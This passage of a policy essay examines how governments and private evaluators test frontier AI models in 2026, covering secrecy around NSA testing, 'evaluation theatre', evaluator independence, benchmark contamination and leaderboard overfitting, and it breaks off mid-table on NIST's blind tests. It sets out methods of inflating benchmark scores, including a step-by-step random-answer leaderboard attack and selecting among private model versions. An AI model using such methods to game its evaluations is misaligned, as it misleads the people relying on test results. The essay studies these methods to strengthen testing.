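On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported a more serious restriction. Citing unnamed sources, it said administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the report and described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. The order contains no instruction to pause public reports and does not name the centre.

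Budd protested in a letter to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's part in testing and praised its "world-class cybersecurity expertise", but wanted the centre to work alongside the agency and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He wrote that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

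When Fall resigned in July, a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still filling in, ABC News reported.

The halt in publication had at least one exception, the report on Kimi K3 that the centre issued jointly with the UK institute three days after Fall's departure became public. The report gave scores with error bars, described the tests and explained how they differed from real networks. Officials may have allowed it because the model was Chinese, or because the British were joint authors. If the first explanation is right, the government was deciding what to publish partly by where a model came from, which would be hard to justify on security grounds alone.

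Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, argued that even the published work on Chinese models had become narrower. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) cited reports that the centre's latest evaluations left out propaganda and censorship, although its instructions in the AI Action Plan were to publish such findings "as appropriate". The Kimi K3 report covers only cyber capability, which fits his complaint. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the changes of director, the deleted documents and the blocked reports.

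### A framework for insiders

The voluntary framework was due at the start of August. On 3 August, a White House official said it was complete but would not describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it.

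Keeping the framework secret surprised people who had read the order, which classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. An official responded, in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that leaving things unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies that had not been invited could not find out the rules, and Nolan (2026) described the resulting complaints in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

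That autumn the administration relied more on the companies and the intelligence agencies. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration did not say how it would check that the companies complied. Days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (AFP, 2026).

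By early November the civilian centre, by then called CAISSI, had still not resumed its reports on models, but it continued to work publicly on methods. Its partner Scale AI released the DualChem results in October, and on 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to uplift studies. Outsiders could therefore help the centre decide how to test models, but they learned little about its results.

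In early December the NSA's influence extended beyond testing. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. The companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The episode supports both sides of the argument. Few people would want a working attack on widely used encryption published before the encryption could be fixed. But if an intelligence agency steers private research through confidential requests, outsiders cannot judge whether those requests are reasonable.

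### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot correct errors in a test they cannot see. Suppose the NSA set its threshold at 50% on a test of 40 separate tasks, with one attempt at each. A model whose true success rate was 45% would still reach the threshold by luck roughly three times in ten, and a model with a true rate of 55% would miss it about one time in five. A developer that knew the number of tasks and its model's score could point out the problem and ask for more attempts, but without that information it could only accept the label. The NSA's own statisticians may well catch such errors, but outsiders could not check whether they had.

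Classifying test results also keeps information from buyers. In the order, Trump asked CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations have few specialists and are unlikely to have staff with security clearances. They would benefit more than most from an independent assessment of what a model can do and how easily an attacker could misuse it.

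Allied governments are in a similar position. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. Britain can run its own tests, but most countries have no institute as large as Britain's and would otherwise depend on the developer's account.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to trust the results. Tech Policy Press argued that the opaque system would undermine trust in the United States and abroad. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warned against accepting AI's most consequential outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Secrecy is a bigger problem when the government doing the testing also promotes the industry. An official might withhold a bad result to protect the country from hackers or a favoured company from embarrassment,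 and outsiders could not tell which.

The case for secrecy is strongest for test items, unrepaired flaws and the results of unreleased models. It is reasonable for the exact threshold, although developers need some idea of where it lies to plan. It is weak for scores on models that attackers can already try. The administration has given little reason to withhold the whole framework, which sets out confidentiality rules and who gets early access. A few details, such as how the government stores a company's model, might help thieves, but officials could remove those and publish the rest.

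### Publishing part of a test

Evaluators can publish some of their work without giving away the dangerous parts. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance written for the Network by Canada's ISED, recommends disclosure by default. It recommends that evaluators state, at a minimum, the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. It also identifies three kinds of material to hold back.

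| Material | What the public can have | Who can have more |
|---|---|---|
| Test items about weapons or cyberattacks | How the evaluator made and checked the items, with a general description and perhaps invented examples | Vetted recipients with a legitimate need |
| Methods of getting past a model's safeguards | A general account that does not reveal the technique | The developer and trusted government institutes |
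| Items that developers could use for training | Part of the set at most | An impartial tester that keeps the rest for later tests |

The guidance does not settle how many test items to withhold. If the evaluator releases half of them, outsiders can inspect a good sample, and a gap between a model's scores on the two halves may reveal contamination. But developers can use the released half to generate similar questions for training, which would raise scores on the secret half too. ISED therefore concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of the items to reduce the risk substantially.

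Several bodies already publish in this way. Scale released DualChem's scores but kept the questions from developers. UK AISI sorts its short cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty and has published results for two open-weight models. Developers can also report a government's findings on its behalf. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the American centre. The American centre may have found nothing, or it may have asked the companies not to mention what it found.

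The US centre also knows how to report its tests safely. ISED recommends the centre's report template to other evaluators, and the Kimi K3 report includes most of the information recommended in the Canadian guidance while revealing no usable attack.

The NSA could do something similar within the terms of the order. It could announce how many models it has assessed and how many crossed the threshold, and describe in general terms what the tests cover, without releasing any of the tasks. The order also allows agencies to share assessments with "researchers as appropriate", so a few independent scientists with security clearances could examine the tasks and the scoring, then say publicly whether they found the method sound.

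## The case that much government testing is for show

Sceptics see much government testing as evaluation theatre, meaning tests that could not have changed any decision. They question an assumption shared by supporters of open testing and supporters of classified testing, that the tests are worth running. A minister can truthfully announce that experts examined a model before its release even if the experts had four days, the company chose what they saw, and nobody had agreed what to do if they found a problem.

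The sceptics include safety engineers, academics, auditors and think tanks. Some want stricter tests, while others think capability evaluation is unsuited to much of what governments use it for.

### Access by invitation

American and British testers usually see an unreleased model only because its developer lets them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that the White House wants the industry to find ways to police itself. One official said that companies worried about their models had "every right, reason and ability" to throttle them. After six companies signed the White House accord at the end of September, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

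The accord calls for outside audits, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that it does not define independence, specify who may carry out the audits or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, though that doesn't make the objection wrong.

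A company can usually weaken a test without refusing it. It can supply an early version of the model, cut the testing time from three weeks to four days, or withhold the version without safeguards. Each of these makes a low score more likely, and testers who complain may get even less access next time. Henry Papadatos, the head of the research group SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' disclosures were good but "only based on their goodwill".

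Evaluators can reply that companies have kept cooperating so far, and that anyone can test an open-weight model. Access also doesn't have to depend on companies' goodwill. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) pointed to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which says developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" need to give outside evaluators free access. These are good answers for routine testing, but they don't help much in Washington or London when a company already suspects that its unreleased model would do badly.

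### Whom the evaluators depend on

If the industry polices itself, private evaluators will do more of the testing, and critics have started to ask who pays them. In September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with testers working inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither existed yet.

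On the same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it tests, a condition that Accenture would be unlikely to meet. They also asked for several evaluators at each company, the same access as the company's senior risk staff, and funding that would continue even after an unflattering result.

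Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the Forum itself in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, tracing links between AI companies and many of its twelve member organisations. In this account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a similar chain linked BP and Shell to a group called "Cleaner Futures".

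*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the Forum's independence standard, AEF-1. Its checklist covers whether staff work for the tested company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left one or are discussing a job with one. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous four years. When METR, a prominent evaluator, assessed Anthropic, one member of the team was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the conflict when it published the assessment, which is how Bak-Coleman found it, but did not treat it as a reason to remove the evaluator.

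METR has said that it takes no money from the leading AI companies. Evaluators also point out that the field is small, and that people who have built these models are often the best at finding what they can do. Government institutes can defend their independence more strongly on funding, since taxpayers pay for them, but they are less protected against companies hiring their staff. A leading AI company can easily offer higher salaries than the civil service, and the US centre and its British counterpart both recruit from the companies they test.

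### What is easy to score

An automatic scorer can check thousands of answers overnight, but finding out whether a model is safe to use in a hospital could take months of observation. Critics think this difference in time has shaped what evaluators measure. Curi traced parts of today's testing to companies' efforts to market new models with coding and mathematics scores. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations take a "performance-only view of the world" and do not measure how often models write insecure code or how much their answers vary with the prompt.

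The complaint predates the current institutes' test programmes. In comments to NIST on President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Wichita State University and its co-signatories divided AI testing into several schools. They described "evals", which look for extreme or harmful capabilities, as the school closest to AI developers and furthest from traditional engineering tests.

A safety score can also rise simply because models have become more capable. Suppose a developer's new model scores 80% on a test of truthfulness, up from 60%. If the test consists of factual questions, the model may just know more facts. One way to check is to rank several models on both the truthfulness test and a general exam, then compare the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. If five models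 come in the same order on both tests except for one swap between neighbours, the correlation is 0.9. Five models are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but if the correlation were similar across fifty, the truthfulness test would add little to what the exam already measures.

Evaluators can fairly reply that scores on a test of hacking ability should rise as models get better at hacking. It is a mistake, though, to present those scores as evidence about a model's safeguards or reliability. A narrow test with a clear answer also has the advantage that another laboratory can repeat it. Testers are trying to measure more difficult things, as NIST's November draft guide to uplift studies shows, but even the better tests may not predict what happens outside them.

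### Results that commit nobody

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that describes how they will find and manage catastrophic risks. Ideally, it contains if-then rules. If a model reaches a certain score on a test of a dangerous capability, a certain safeguard must be working, and if it isn't, the company pauses.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development,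 and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

Vague wording also helps companies legally. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise only to consider something. The researchers scored written commitments rather than conduct, so a company with a poor framework may behave better than its score implies. Companies may also have tightened their policies since 2025. Still, an outsider who saw a bad test result could not have predicted from most of these frameworks what the company would do next.

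Neither the US centre nor the UK institute can block a release, so when they jointly reported that Kimi K3's safeguards were weak, they could not require its Chinese developer to wait.

The best reply to the critics is that testers can get faults fixed without legal power. A company has obvious reasons to fix weaknesses such as those the UK institute found in biological safeguards. A finding can also delay a release, as it did when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic made that decision itself, and another company could have decided differently. The critics' case is therefore weak when a fault is easy to fix, but much stronger when the only remedy is to delay a launch.

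### A lower bar for national security

Engineers who work on nuclear plants and weapons have long had methods for deciding whether a system is safe enough. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety groups are replacing these methods with weaker ones while keeping the old vocabulary. They call this "safety revisionism".

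Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, later helped to found modern risk analysis. He thought that experts should estimate how many people a technology might kill and how likely that was, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much of the risk to accept. He regarded it as a mark of autocracy when the experts who measure a risk also decide to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, which was roughly the level of risk people accept in daily life.

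An agreed limit gives engineers a target. One common form is the Safety Integrity Level, which sets how often a safety system may fail when someone needs it. Level 1 allows failure in 1% to 10% of those cases, while level 4, the strictest, allows it in 0.001% to 0.01%.

These targets are hard to demonstrate by testing alone. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 10%, a tester needs 29 trials without a failure. To be equally confident that p is below 0.01%, the tester needs about 30,000. An evaluation with 400 trials, a respectable size for an AI model, could support level 2 at best, and only if the trials resembled actual use.

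No country has agreed on a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that companies have stepped in with limits of their own and defended them by pointing to a race with China and to speculative risks of extinction. In their view, the people who profit from a technology are deciding how many deaths it may cause. Companies have also changed the meaning of familiar terms in ways that make the substitution hard to notice:

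| Term | Meaning in safety engineering | Meaning the critics find in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from risks that people have not agreed to tolerate | A model's alignment with human intentions, or limits on the spread of its capabilities |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting | A way to set a target or reduce a risk |
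| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one | Probing a model for harmful outputs and then patching its safeguards |

Defence engineers also check two things that a general benchmark cannot: whether a system meets its safety specification (verification), and whether it does its intended job, where people will use it, without unacceptable risk (validation). Both checks require someone to state the job first. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle. They argue that a high score on puzzles is little evidence of whether a model can help select targets in a war.

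Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for military use. The task force relied on capability evaluations rather than established defence methods, and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Commercial models also bring new weaknesses into military systems, since an attacker could tamper with the models' training data. Few independent people can check how the models work or how soldiers use them, because companies keep the first secret and the military classifies the second. An officer who reads that a product has a "safety case" may believe it met the traditional standard. The researchers conclude that rushing AI into service in the name of national security could leave the country less secure.

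The paper states that today's neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which has become hard to reconcile with models that find flaws the software's developers had missed. But its argument about standards does not depend on that claim.

A better reply is that evaluators are usually asking a different question. A government that wants to know whether criminals could use a model to attack a hospital has to test what the model can do, and it cannot specify every use in advance because the criminals will choose them. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability evaluations can be useful when they draw on proper safety methods. Their criticism is strongest when an agency treats a score designed to measure danger from an enemy's use as proof that its own staff can rely on the model.

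It is also uncertain whether the methods used to assess nuclear risk would work for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that the classic methods break a disaster down into component failures, give each a probability and combine them. This works for a reactor because engineers can list most of the ways a pump or valve might fail. A general-purpose model working in an open-ended environment can fail in ways nobody listed, and its errors may look like good answers. Researchers have begun to adapt the methods, for example by estimating bands of risk instead of exact probabilities.

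That reply explains why the old standard is hard to apply, but it doesn't supply a new one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* found that the Defense Department lacks standardised, comprehensive safety benchmarks for AI. It recommends more benchmarking, tied to the needs of each mission. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably accept tying benchmarks to missions but distrust the call for more of them.

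### Who should choose the evaluator?

In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh noted in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* that carmakers, toymakers, aircraft manufacturers and drug companies cannot simply certify their own products, and that public companies need outside auditors. They wrote that AI safety claims still rely "entirely" on evaluations by the developer or a vendor it selected. This is overstated, because government institutes test models too, but it describes much of the private market fairly well.

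Garcia and Siegel Singh do not think a bigger government laboratory would be enough. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. They would have private auditors do the testing, while a federal clearinghouse did three things:

- accredit auditors against minimum standards;
- collect fees from companies that opt in, to give auditors a steady income;
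- assign an auditor to each job, so that the developer cannot choose its own.

How auditors are assigned may matter most. Suppose five accredited auditors have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of failing the same flawed model. A developer that knows their reputations will hire the first and face a 10% risk of failure. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random, the average risk rises to 50%, even if no auditor becomes stricter. The gap could grow over time, because auditors who no longer need to please developers can be tougher.

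The clearinghouse's weak point is that it is opt-in, so a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out. It would solve the problem of dependence but not the problem of voluntary access. Congress could change that, or federal agencies could refuse to buy unaudited models. A draft House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, already includes a subtitle on transparency and independent verification.

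Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposed a narrower plan, a pooled fund with rules on who qualifies as an assessor. The requirements would include a record of finding faults in AI systems and good internal security. Independent management of the fund could ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly built accreditation system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", which might happen if a company could answer every complaint by producing a certificate.

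### A test for evaluation theatre

One way to recognise evaluation theatre is to ask whether a test could change a decision. For that to happen, the test must detect a problem, the finding must reach someone who can act, and that person must act. If the chances of those steps are 80%, 50% and 25%, the test has a 10% chance of making a difference when a problem exists. If any of them is zero, the test is theatre, however skilled the testers are.

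Five questions follow from this. The last two matter because outsiders can rarely observe the steps directly and whoever pays may be able to influence all of them.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Was the suite fixed in advance? | The tester recorded the tasks, scoring rule and number of attempts before seeing any results | Someone dropped tasks after the first scores came in |
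| Could a bad result have been reported? | The tester could send it to officials and publish it without the developer's consent | The developer could veto or rewrite it |
| Was a decision tied to it? | Someone had stated what would happen at a given score | The policy says the company "may consider" action |
| Could outsiders check it? | Independent experts could examine the method and results | The public learned only that a test took place |
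| Who paid? | The tester's income did not depend on the finding | The developer chose, paid and could replace the tester |

A secret test can still do well on these questions. Before testing begins, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of tasks. The hash reveals nothing useful about the tasks, but it will no longer match the file if anyone changes the tasks later. Scientists with security clearances can check what the hash can't show.

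Larkfield, an invented company, lets a national institute test its new model before release. The institute prepares 60 hacking tasks, and the model solves 27 of them, or 45%. Under Larkfield's safety policy, the company will "consider" restricting the model if it scores 40% or more. Larkfield complains that 12 tasks involve outdated software, and the institute agrees to remove them. The model had solved nine of those, so its score falls to 18 out of 48, or 37.5%. Larkfield releases the model on schedule and announces that government experts tested it.

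The institute changed the test suite after seeing the score. A bad result could have reached ministers, but under the testing agreement the institute needed Larkfield's consent to publish. No decision depended on the score, since the policy promised only that the score would be considered and ministers had no power to stop the release. Outsiders could not have discovered that 12 tasks were missing. Taxpayers funded the testing, which is reassuring, but the institute also wanted access to Larkfield's next model.

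As a check on whether to release the model, the test was for show, even though the testers were competent and nobody lied. If they had also found a hole in the safeguards and Larkfield had closed it, that part of the work would have been useful. The objection to the 12 tasks may have been right, but it should have come before the test. If the two sides had agreed on the task list beforehand, and Larkfield had promised to delay the release at 40%, the same staff running the same 60 tasks would have delayed the launch.

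## Do held-out tests show what public benchmarks hide?

A score can be too high even if the institute fixes its task list in advance, reports freely and ties a decision to the result. The developer may have trained the model on the test questions, or someone may have tried many models on the same test and kept the one that did best. A held-out test largely solves the first problem if the questions stay secret. It solves the second only if the tester also limits how often developers can test their models and how much they learn from each attempt.

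### Questions in the training data

Developers train their models on much of the public internet, where benchmark questions turn up in papers, code repositories and forum posts, so contamination can happen without anyone cheating. If a model could answer 60% of a benchmark's questions unaided and has memorised the answers to one question in ten, it will score 0.9 × 60 + 10, or 64%, and a four-point gain is often enough to overtake a rival.

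Estimates of benchmark contamination vary widely. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites earlier work that found contamination of up to 45% on commonly used benchmarks. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) sampled 513 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in 57 subjects, and looked for matching text. The contamination rate was 13.8% overall and 66.7% in philosophy. The sample averages nine questions per subject, so the philosophy figure probably means six questions out of nine. Reddy estimated that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. The six models in the audit, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old. Matching text also shows only that a model could have seen a question.

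*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study from November, provides more direct evidence. It covers 20 benchmarks and includes base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to be useful assistants. Some of these models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input, which would be hard to do without having seen the test. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked examples, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. They also found signs that agents recalled tests meant to be hidden from them, and concluded that contamination had worsened sharply within a month.

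Giving no credit for memorised questions is slightly harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. But the method probably misses models trained on reworded copies, since they would be unlikely to reproduce the original wording.

### Picking the best of many

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, gets new questions from its users every day, so memorising answers is much less useful. But developers could still get misleading scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

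Suppose 27 equally good models take a 285-question test, and each has a 50% chance of getting any question right. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 56% on average, purely by luck. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but it would always favour the developer.

The study also found that the site's data went mostly to large companies. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of it, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%. A company with more of the users' questions can train its next model to answer that kind of question, even if no question appears twice.

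### Fresh copies of old tests

One way to look for both problems is to build a new test by the same procedure as the old one and give both tests to the same models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for years. They gathered 10,000 new photographs by following the original procedure, and the models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones.

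The researchers concluded that scores probably fell because the new photographs were a little harder. If researchers had merely overfitted their models to the old test, later models should have lost the most. Instead, the models stayed in almost the same order, and each point of improvement on the old photographs brought more than a point on the new ones.

Results for language models were more mixed. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school arithmetic problems that matched a popular public set called GSM8K in difficulty. Several families of models scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points, but many leading models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems word for word tended to have bigger drops (rank correlation of about 0.6).

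A drop in score is therefore weak evidence of contamination or selection unless the tester knows how much harder the new test is. Testers can estimate this from models finished before the public test came out, which cannot have seen it. Suppose these models fall by six points on average, while a suspect model falls from 85% to 70%. The new test is then probably about six points harder, and contamination or selection may explain the other nine points. Researchers had no such comparison for ImageNet and had to rely on the ranking of the models instead.

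The older studies suggest that held-out tests once exposed problems with a minority of models and left the rest of the ranking roughly intact. The November findings are more worrying because the ranking changed. A government choosing between two models with similar scores on a public benchmark now has good reason to want a private benchmark.

### How far off one score can be

Even when the questions are secret, a model's score depends partly on luck in which ones are drawn. If a tester draws n questions at random from all those it might have asked, and gives them to one model that nobody adjusted to fit them, the score will be within √(ln(2/d)/(2n)) of the model's true success rate with probability at least 1 − d. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from this result, known as Hoeffding's inequality.

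For a 95% guarantee, d is 0.05 and ln(2/d) is about 3.69. With 285 questions, the margin is √(3.69/570), or about 8 percentage points. ExploitBench has 41 software flaws, which gives a margin of about 21 points, so a score of 50% would be compatible with a true rate from 29% to 71%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

If the tester wants the guarantee to hold for k models at once, and all k were fixed beforehand, the formula becomes √(ln(2k/d)/(2n)).

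| Questions | Margin for one model | Margin for 100 models fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 21 points | 32 points |
| 285 | 8 points | 12 points |
| 600 | 5.5 points | 8 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2 points |

These margins are cautious because the formula works for any true rate. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 6 points for a single model on 285 questions.

Small held-out sets are better for comparing models than for measuring how good any one of them is, because testers can compare two models on the same questions. Suppose two models take the same 285 questions. Only model A is right on 30 of them and only model B is right on 12, so A leads by 18 questions, or 6.3 percentage points. If testers treat the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, and the lead could easily be luck. Comparing the answers question by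 question cuts the standard error to about 2.2 points, which makes the lead fairly convincing.

### What feedback gives away

Each margin in the table holds only if the developer chooses its models before seeing any scores. Once a developer changes a model in response to a score, the next model depends partly on the quirks of that set of questions. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how competitors' scores on a public leaderboard can keep improving while their models' true performance does not.

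The guarantee weakens when a developer uses feedback from the test, because it must then cover every model the developer might have submitted. Suppose a developer submits 20 models and learns one yes-or-no fact after each, such as whether the score passed 50%. The second model could be one of two, the third one of four, and the twentieth one of more than 500,000, which makes about a million possible models in total. On 285 questions, the margin for 20 models is 11 points if the developer fixed them in advance and 18 points if it used this feedback. An exact score gives the developer far more information than one yes-or-no fact.

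Blum and Hardt also built a practical attack on the leaderboards of Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions. Competitors there could see the test questions but not the answers. The simulated test had 12,000 yes-or-no questions, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The attacker works as follows:

1. Submit many sheets of random answers.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50%.
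3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

Each kept sheet is right slightly more than half the time on the 4,000 questions that count, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 500 random sheets can raise the score to about 58% without any knowledge of the subject. The inflation grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions that count. On the other 8,000 questions, the final answers were no better than guesses.

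Honest researchers can also get misleadingly high scores by reusing a holdout set. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and another 10,000 in a holdout set. Each example had 10,000 measurements and a random label, so no method could be expected to beat 50% on new data. The analyst used a procedure that would not look unusual in a laboratory, finding measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combining 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the holdout set.

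Developers can't run the sheet-by-sheet attack on a test whose questions they have never seen, but they can still submit successive versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives competitors less information. The organiser picks a step, say one percentage point, and records the competitor's best score so far, say 70%. A submission that scores 70.6% hasn't beaten the record by a full step, so the competitor sees 70% again. A submission that scores 71.4% has beaten it by more than a step, so the organiser rounds the score to the nearest step and announces 71%. With one-point steps, the announced score can rise at most about 100 times, so even a million submissions reveal limited information.

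In theory, the Ladder's error grows only with the cube root of log(kn)/n, where k is again the number of submissions. The random-answer attack biased its scores only slightly. The researchers also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder ranked them almost the same as Kaggle had. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay was mainly evidence that the Ladder does no harm.

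The Ladder's formal guarantee needs a great deal of data. With 285 questions, ten-point steps and 100 submissions, the theorem allows an error of more than 50 points, which is too large to be useful. The Ladder also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts per participant. Testers would therefore need to watch for companies that submit through several subsidiaries.

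The reusable holdout uses two sets of examples, one that the analyst may study freely and one that stays hidden. When the analyst asks how well a model does, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the model's scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, 4 points in the experiment, the analyst sees only the score on the open set. If they differ by more, the analyst sees the hidden score with random noise added. After giving a fixed number of these noisy scores, the algorithm stops answering. Small random changes to the threshold also make it hard to work out the hidden score by asking repeatedly.

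The noise comes from differential privacy, a method first designed to protect the privacy of people in databases. It ensures that changing any single example barely affects the chance of any answer, so the analyst cannot learn much about individual examples. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with Thresholdout, the 63% result did not recur. In a second experiment, with 20 measurements that did carry some information, the analyst still found a good classifier. Hardt notes that the number of times an analyst can use the hidden set grows roughly with the square of its size.

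A government institute could publish some questions for practice and keep similar ones secret. It would tell developers about their scores on the secret questions only when these differed clearly from their practice scores. For a test with a few hundred questions, though, the simplest protection is to allow very few submissions.

The Ladder may also help explain the ImageNet result. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who use a test only to check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best score are more or less running the Ladder by hand. A company that searches through 27 private versions for a flattering score is doing something quite different.

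### NIST's blind tests

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers have never seen (NIST, 2026). NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, rather than the US centre, and none of the first three tests is about weapons or hacking. Even so, it is the clearest public example of how a government can organise held-out testing.

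Outsiders can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider supplies an original dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data and measures. Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules. For example, a hospital with private scans could learn which model reads them best without building its own testing team.

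In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one system, an openly available model from autumn 2025 that NIST called "Example Model 1". NIST publishes a 95% interval with each score.

| Task | Trials | Measure (lower is better) | Result and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
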